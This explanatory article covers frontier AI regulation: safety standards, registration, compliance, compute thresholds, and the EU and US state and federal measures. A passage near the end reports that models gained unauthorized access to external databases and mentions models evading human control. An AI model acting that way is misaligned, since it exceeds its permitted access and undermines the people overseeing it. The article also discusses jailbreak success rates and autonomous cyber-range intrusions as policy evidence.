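# Regulating frontier AI developers: safety standards, registration and reporting, and compliance

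## The 2023 proposal and the rules that followed it

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, standards and official agreements that apply to companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. It binds the developer, often before anyone outside the company has used the model, whereas most other AI rules address a particular use, such as an employer screening job applicants with AI. By December 2026 the European Union and three US states had laws of this kind, the White House had voluntary commitments from six companies, and members of Congress had put forward three bills. In July 2023, well before most of these measures existed, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divided the subject into safety standards, registration and reporting, and compliance. That division still fits the laws well enough to use in describing them.

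### Foundation models, weights and the life of a model

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A system that only recommends videos, or only predicts how toxic a chemical is, is not a foundation model, even if someone could do great harm with it.

Training leaves the developer with a file of numbers, the model weights, which determine the model's output for any input. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run and alter the model without paying to train it again, which is why so many of the rules below concern theft. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

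In rough outline, a model is first trained to predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of text, while an automatic procedure adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The developer's staff, and sometimes outsiders, then test what the model can do. Some of these tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether it could do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to build a weapon. The developer can release the model as a chatbot, through an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to it, or by publishing the weights themselves.

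The model's abilities keep changing after release. Customers train it a little further on their own data (fine-tuning) or connect it to a search engine. Users also find better ways of asking. For example, they discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved the answers without any change to the weights. So a test result from release day can go out of date.

The stages also overlap. Companies use their models internally and show them to paid testers before any public launch, and a thief can steal the weights even earlier. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to cover development, release and the period afterwards.

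### Who wrote the proposal

OpenAI posted the paper by Anderljung and colleagues on its website on 6 July 2023. It has 24 authors. Of the six who led the work, two were at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind; the rest came from policy institutes and a university. The other 18 included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, other staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, academics, and two people from the law firm Akin Gump. According to a note on the first page, not every author endorses every claim, and authorship does not imply endorsement by an author's employer, so the paper cannot be cited as the position of OpenAI, Google or Microsoft.

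Still, people employed by the companies helped to design the rules for those companies. One worry is that such rules will suit large firms that can afford lawyers and burden small ones that cannot. The authors conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and wrote that its designers should work against this. The paper is also a policy argument, not an empirical study. It relies heavily on comparisons with aviation, medicines and banking, and readers who think those industries are too unlike AI will find it less persuasive.

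"Frontier AI Regulation" defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the proposed precautions have to be taken before anyone knows whether the danger is real. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too loose for a statute, and later laws mostly use the amount of computation in training instead. It singles out these models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread quickly.

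### The three building blocks

A safety standard is a stated requirement for how a developer builds, tests, secures or releases a model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested four to begin with, but they cared more about the process for producing and revising them. Developers would try out practices with academics and civil society groups. The ones that worked would become accepted good practice, then national and international standards, and eventually perhaps legal requirements. Governments could speed this up by funding research on tests, supporting auditing organizations and requiring proof of testing for the AI systems they buy. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, which was the main obstacle in 2023.

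Regulatory visibility is how much a regulator knows about who is developing which models, and how. Its simplest form is registration, which requires an organization to tell the regulator that it is a frontier developer or has a frontier model, but not to get permission. The proposal also described voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports like those US securities law has required of listed companies since 1934, audits, and legal protection for employees who report dangers. Because a government file on how the best models work would be worth stealing, the proposal advised regulators to collect only what they clearly need and to show it to few people.

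Compliance covers the ways of making developers meet the standards. The mildest is voluntary certification, where an outside body confirms that a company follows a standard it chose to adopt. A stricter one gives a supervisory authority, the public body that checks compliance, the power to name offenders, fine them or shut them out of the market. The strictest, meant to prevent breaches rather than punish them, is a licence, the government permission a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model. The authors thought self-regulation would probably not be enough for frontier models. But they would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and feared that licensing the models of 2023 would burden developers more than the risk justified.

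### Why one block fails without the others

Without an agreed test, developers can obey the same testing law and produce results that nobody can compare. For example, a law might require only that developers test, before release, whether a model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon. One developer could give its model a multiple-choice virology exam and report no concern, while another could have novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help and report some concern.

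If there is an agreed test but no registration, a small company can train a model just as capable without the regulator knowing the company exists, so the regulator does not notice that a test result is missing. If there is registration too but no penalty, the company, a few weeks behind a rival, can skip the test and release the model anyway, and the regulator will know but be unable to act.

The same dependence means that the order in which obligations take effect matters. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticized OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules for listing obligations side by side, although several of them cannot work until others are in place. The blueprint's evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits all rely on methods that do not exist yet.

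Anderljung and colleagues' partial answer was that governments could start on standards and visibility at once and bring in stricter enforcement when the evidence justified it. They recognized the danger that rules introduced in careful sequence would arrive too late for such a fast-moving technology. That danger has become more pressing. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the bills now in Congress, would start only after 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem.

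### Voluntary standards, binding rules and company policies

People often use "safety standard" for three kinds of text, which differ in who wrote them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

A safety framework is a company's own policy setting out which risks it tests for, what levels it treats as dangerous and how it responds when a risk reaches them. The company can change the framework unless a law prevents it. A voluntary standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, comes from an outside body, and companies choose whether to adopt it. A binding rule has the force of law, and an authority can punish a company for breaking it.

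Real instruments mix these. California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to write and publish a safety framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The duty is binding, but the company largely decides what the framework contains. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this kind of law, arguing that mandated transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A coalition of advocacy groups took the opposite view in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories wanted government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory standards.

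Both camps accept binding law but disagree about who should write its content. AEI's case is strong where nobody yet knows what the right requirement is, but weaker where a company writes itself a lenient framework and follows it fully.

The EU combines binding and voluntary rules in a different way. Its AI Act is binding, but developers can choose whether to sign the accompanying Code of Practice. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it meets the Act's duties. One that doesn't sign still has those duties and must show compliance some other way.

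The hardest case to classify is OpenAI's release of its GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026, which the company first limited to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI as saying that the US government had asked for the limit, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, because an executive order of June 2026 had set up only a voluntary arrangement for showing models to the government before release, but in practice the company waited for permission. That is close to a licence, except that no statute fixed the criteria or gave the company a right of appeal.

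### Where things stood in December 2026

Of the three enacted state laws, only California's SB 53 is in effect. It has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois law was signed in July 2026 and that the first compulsory audits will take place in 2028.

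At the federal level, companies have made commitments, but Congress has passed no legislation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

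The bills in Congress have changed quickly, above all on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill includes minimum requirements for safety frameworks, registrations and incident reports sent to a new Commerce Department official, and licensed outside verifiers. According to BillTrack50, that version would still have displaced many state rules on frontier developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to House committees on 23 July.

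Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The bill now has two competitors. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. None of the three current texts would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

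| Instrument | Place | Status on 5 December 2026 | Building blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | European Union | Act in force since August 2024, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; Code voluntary, published July 2025 | All three |
| SB 53 | California | In force since January 2026 | Visibility and compliance; developers write their own frameworks |
| RAISE Act | New York | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As California, plus registration |
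| SB 315 | Illinois | Enacted July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | As New York, plus outside audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | United States | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Standards (due January 2027) and outside audits; no legal penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | US Congress | Not law; July bill sent to House committees, since revised by Trahan | Visibility and compliance; no binding federal safety standards in the revised text |
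| MONITOR Act | US Congress | Not law; announced in the Senate 3 December 2026 | All three, with approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | US Congress | Not law; House discussion draft | All three, with government-set standards |

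## Why regulate developers and not only harmful uses

Breaking into a company's network is a crime whatever software the intruder uses, and so is making a biological weapon. A legislature could leave it at that, and punish people who do harm with AI as it punishes everyone else. Many existing and proposed AI rules take a similar line and attach duties to risky settings such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules useful but incomplete. A regulator can find a hospital or an electricity company and inspect it, but it can't do that with a criminal gang or a hostile government. Their case for putting duties on the developer as well runs roughly as follows:

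1. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected (the unexpected capabilities problem).
2. Nobody can reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use (the deployment safety problem).
3. Capabilities spread quickly, through open release, reproduction or theft (the proliferation problem).
4. Companies will not deal with these problems adequately by regulating themselves.
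5. So government must act on development and release as well as on use.

The problems described in the first three premises make one another worse. A developer can't build a safeguard against a capability it doesn't know about, and if it has already published the model's weights, it can't recall them when it discovers the capability. The argument also relies on an unlisted assumption, that government control over developers would do less harm than it prevents. Some of the best-known critics accept most of the premises but reject that assumption.

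### The dispute over sudden capabilities

As developers add computation and data, a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly. Anderljung and colleagues granted this, but pointed to skills that seemed to appear suddenly, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a regulator can infer little about the next model from a reassuring test of the current one.

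In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that new abilities might only seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score models' answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the argument, sharp jumps appear with all-or-nothing measures such as exact match, while the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text rises smoothly and predictably.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a model gets each part right with probability *p*, independently of the others, so it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. If successive models raise *p* from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.6% to 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. Someone who looks only at complete answers would see almost no ability at first and then a sudden jump.

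The dispute continues. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) survey the research and conclude that smoother measures remove some but not all of the jumps. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into a group that has an ability and a group that lacks it. Berti and colleagues also think both sides have relied too much on test scores, and would rather look for a mechanism inside the model that explains the new ability.

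This debate matters less for safety rules than its intensity suggests, because some harms are all-or-nothing too. If an attack has 32 steps and every one must succeed, an attacker who gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 3% of the time, while one who gets each step right 98% of the time completes it about half the time. An eight-point improvement at each step therefore turns a slight danger into a serious one. One practical lesson from Schaeffer's argument is that testers who score the steps separately have a better chance of seeing the change coming.

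### What the 2026 cyber tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this kind of skill on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had been released only to selected organizations, became the first model to complete it.

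AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, software that guards individual machines, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders did not put in a weak path for models to find. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login credentials for the network. It had to take control of the research section by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password, and AISI gave it no instructions beyond that goal.

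In December 2026, AISI published the results for three OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The run counts come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
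| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder, and AISI had disabled a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well with the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer defences. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the shortcut can't fully explain why the attack succeeded. AISI also noted that a bigger budget or a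 human steering the model could improve the results.

The security company Irregular tested two of the same models on graded sets of challenges and found a more gradual improvement than the jump from no successes to only successes, which looks like a textbook case of emergence. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, shows that the success rate rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade. The older model therefore already had a good deal of the skill, much as Schaeffer would expect.

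The result still surprised AISI, which was best placed to predict it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". That supports the first half of premise 1. The case gives less support to the second half, about capabilities going undetected, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and OpenAI launched it with its own "Critical" rating for cyber capability. OpenAI and AISI found the capability because they looked for it, which is an argument for ensuring that someone always tests for such capabilities.

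### The biology trial

Biological weapons are the other standard example of a dangerous capability, and the best experiment in that area points the other way. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The experiment randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

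Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. But with so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and there were signs of one. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a slight reduction (0.74) to a large gain (2.62).

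Results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also requires skills those tests don't measure, such as steady hands, sterile technique and the ability to tell when a procedure is going wrong. Participants in both groups of Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

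A rule triggered by a written biology test could therefore treat a model as dangerous when it adds little to what a novice can do, which is a serious problem for anyone writing thresholds. The finding is weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, which are well over a year newer than those tested. Cyberattacks have no laboratory stage to slow them down. The evidence for premise 1 is strong for hacking but so far thin for biology.

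### Why safeguards leak

Users look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get round a model's trained refusals. Refusals have become much more robust. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still fails to refuse about one request in twelve. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through.

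Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. A user who keeps trying may lose access. But a developer can monitor and restrict users this way only while the model runs on computers it controls.

A further difficulty, which better training can't remove, is that whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of copywriting, where the same text may be harmless in a company's internal newsletter and harmful in a propaganda campaign. So a developer that blocks more misuse will usually block more legitimate use too. Critics of the 2023 proposal hardly dispute premise 2, but they conclude from the same observation that the model is the wrong place to put the controls.

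### How quickly capabilities spread

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly measures how long a capability stays under its developer's control. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag by taking each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

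The lag for open models shrinks when a new one appears and then grows until the next. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. An average over many months is steadier, and Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Both figures leave out models that companies have not released, so a capability may be older than the public record shows.

Open-weight models appear to lag further behind the frontier in dangerous cyber skills than in general ability. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry reached a similar figure for Epoch AI with a later model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

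In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model that was about to become open-weight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was well below the frontier. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In 41 tasks that involved writing attack code for known flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target program, while the leading models did so in an average of 20. But it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after a model first did so, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

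Even good safeguards on an open-weight model would not last, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The developer also cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Such models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long cyber-range run cost $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the older closed models it used for comparison.

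AISI also lists benefits of openness. Users can run a model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change, and some safety research needs access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes users whom a closed supplier would probably never serve, such as a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a phone signal. However, most of these models are small and far from the frontier.

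Premise 3 is true, but it supports the conclusion less strongly than it seems to. If a Chinese company publishes a comparable model a few months later, an American law that makes an American developer careful delays harmful uses by only those few months. Defenders reply that the delay is still useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people protecting networks can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. The value of the delay depends on whether they use it to do so.

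### Whether companies keep their promises

Companies that regulate themselves are likely to do too little, for a reason familiar in economics. A company that delays a model for more tests bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to other people. If its rivals don't wait, it may lose customers without making anyone much safer.

A developer's record can be checked against its promises, at least in part. In 2023 some AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments on outside testing and the protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On the security of model weights,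 the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score on security may mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. But a regulator with no access to the company couldn't tell which was true.

When a company is accused of breaking a voluntary pledge, nobody has the authority to decide whether it did. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies pledged to be open about how they assess the risks of their frontier models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first document on the model's safety testing about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its pledge, and Google said it was honouring its commitments.

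Companies sometimes hold back without being legally required to, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But voluntary schemes can leave out whole groups of developers. The White House's voluntary review of cyber risks so far does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

All this supports a modest version of premise 4, in which companies do much of the safety work and somebody else checks it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's law on these lines. Frontier companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions, but it makes them disclose the evidence and lets public bodies test their claims. The paper presents this as a way through an evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts early may lock in bad rules and one that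 waits for proof may act after the harm. A law that produces evidence is useful whether the government acts early or waits.

### The case for regulating uses and hardening society

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, responded to the 2023 proposal that same month in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued for regulating applications and leaving development open, because a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can build one that is incapable of bad uses. In his view, a government that required models to be safe would end up controlling who could have full access to them. The few companies and agencies with access would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and the people who most wanted power would try hardest to get access. Outsiders would lose the means to study the models and build defences.

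Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and institutions adapt slowly. They argue that a model that can do something in a test is still a long way from changing what happens outside it. They also think defences against misuse belong mainly downstream of the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can see where the message came from and how many people received it. They argue that restrictions meant to keep models out of the wrong hands would be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and would concentrate AI in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means making society better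 at absorbing and repelling attacks, whichever model the attacker used.

These critics reject different parts of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor weaken premise 1 by separating capability from danger, and the biology trial is the sort of result they would expect. The Zero Energy result fits their view less well, although a simulated network with no defenders gives little evidence of how a well-run security team would cope. Narayanan, Kapoor and Howard all accept premise 2 and build on it. They also accept that models spread, but draw the opposite conclusion from premise 3, arguing that if control will fail anyway, a government should spend its effort on defence. Howard mainly disputes the unstated assumption that control does less harm than it prevents.

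Supporters of the 2023 proposal can agree with much of this, but they deny that hardening society will be enough by itself. Anderljung and colleagues welcomed such efforts and suggested that companies selling made-to-order DNA should screen for dangerous sequences. The main disagreement is over how quickly potential victims can improve their defences. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His own company used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a breach. In the same article a critic, Papadatos, calls Delangue's claim overstated, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different victims, because a technology company can put a new defence in place within days, while a small clinic may run the same old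 software for years.

Rules on use also assume that someone is using the model. They do little about a model that causes harm inside the company that built it, before there are any customers, or one that does something nobody asked for. Anderljung and colleagues listed evasion of human control among the dangers that concerned them, though in 2023 this was largely speculation. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues wrote that models had gained unauthorized access to external databases. When no outsider has given a harmful instruction, the developer is the obvious party to regulate.

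The objection about power is harder to answer, because the 2023 paper raised the same concern about incumbents. It proposed keeping burdens on small developers low and subsidizing the cost of compliance. Howard's objection also applies more directly to a licence than to a duty to register and report, which leaves every company free to train and publish what it likes. Narayanan and Kapoor are close to their opponents on regulatory visibility, since they want governments to monitor AI's uses, risks and failures, and favour transparency requirements for high-stakes systems.

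## Which models and developers are covered

A company needs to know whether these laws apply to it. The 2023 definition, a highly capable model that *could* be dangerous, doesn't help much, because a developer learns how dangerous a model is by testing it, and the decisive tests come after training. Some precautions have to start earlier. For example, security rules have to apply during training because a thief can copy the weights of a half-finished model. Legislators therefore need a proxy for danger, a quantity that the developer knows in advance and an official can check.

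### Five candidate tests

The usual measure for deciding which models are covered is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Developers have to plan it because they must buy or rent the chips. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, would together perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need about 174 days to reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A developer can do this calculation before it starts training, and the cloud provider that rents out the chips can check it. But training compute doesn't directly measure what the model can do.

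A legal threshold based on measured capability tracks danger more closely. For example, a law could cover any model that completes a certain simulated cyberattack. But the test results arrive late, and a developer that tests half-heartedly can get a low score and escape the law.

Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts and shows which companies can afford lawyers and auditors, but it is a poor guide to what a company is building. Research spending is a better guide because it includes failed experiments and the many small training runs left out of any single model's total, though companies have some freedom in deciding what to book as AI research. The number of users indicates how many people a faulty model could affect. But it is zero until release, so it misses internal use, and it can't be counted when anyone may download the model's weights.

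*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academic experts wrote for the state's governor, compared these kinds of tests. It found compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures but recommended combining it with others, and it raised doubts about general tests of a developer's size. California's legislature then combined compute with a test of developer size based on annual revenue.

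The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, taking account of its capabilities and reach. The Act presumes that a model has high reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

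### Working out a model's training compute

For a large language model, a simple approximation gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

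A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is above the EU's line and below the 10^26 that the US states use. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was a real model of about this size, and Meta gave its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25. With a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the total is

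6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is above both lines.

A model's advertised size can be a poor guide to its training compute, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

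### What the total leaves out

The formula covers only text prediction, the first stage of training. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This takes about eight operations per parameter for each token the model generates, two to generate the token and six to train on it. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated and trained on 25 trillion tokens this way, that would add 8 × 10^25 operations and bring its total to almost 1.2 × 10^26. California counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original run, according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide to SB 53 by the law firm Orrick. A developer can therefore push an existing model over the threshold months after the first stage ended.

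No version of the total includes the computation a model uses to answer questions after training. A model given hours to work can solve problems that it fails when it must answer immediately, so two users of the same model may have access to quite different capabilities.

Distillation is a bigger gap in coverage. A developer has a large model write millions of answers and trains a small model to imitate them. The small model gains much of the large one's skill, but its own training may use very little compute.

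Training methods also become more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, well under the American threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips allow more companies to cross it. A fixed threshold therefore gradually misses some capable models and covers others that are no longer remarkable.

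### The argument over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the fullest case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to justify writing a fixed number into law. For example, much smaller models from 2024, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, outperformed Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. She suggested thresholds that are updated as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

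In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use training compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Their reasons were that more compute has generally meant more capability, that developers can easily measure it before training, and that outsiders can verify it. They recommended that regulators then use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what precautions a model needs.

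This defence answers half of Hooker's criticism. Regulators can release a harmless model that the filter catches after a closer look, with modest extra work, but nobody looks more closely at a dangerous model that the filter misses. The defence is therefore strongest for the EU's arrangement, in which a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. The American state laws have no such second stage, so whether a model is covered depends on the filter alone.

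A fixed compute threshold may also soon cover many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They found that a moving threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run yet, would cover only about 15 new models a year. This would keep a regulator's workload steady, but a model would drop out of coverage because someone else had trained a larger one, even if the smaller model was as dangerous as before.

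### The veto of SB 1047

The same dispute contributed to the defeat of California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he asked for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and his request led to the expert group behind the California report.

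Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, but that is a reason to add a second threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made the 10^26 threshold prominent in American policy, had already done this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

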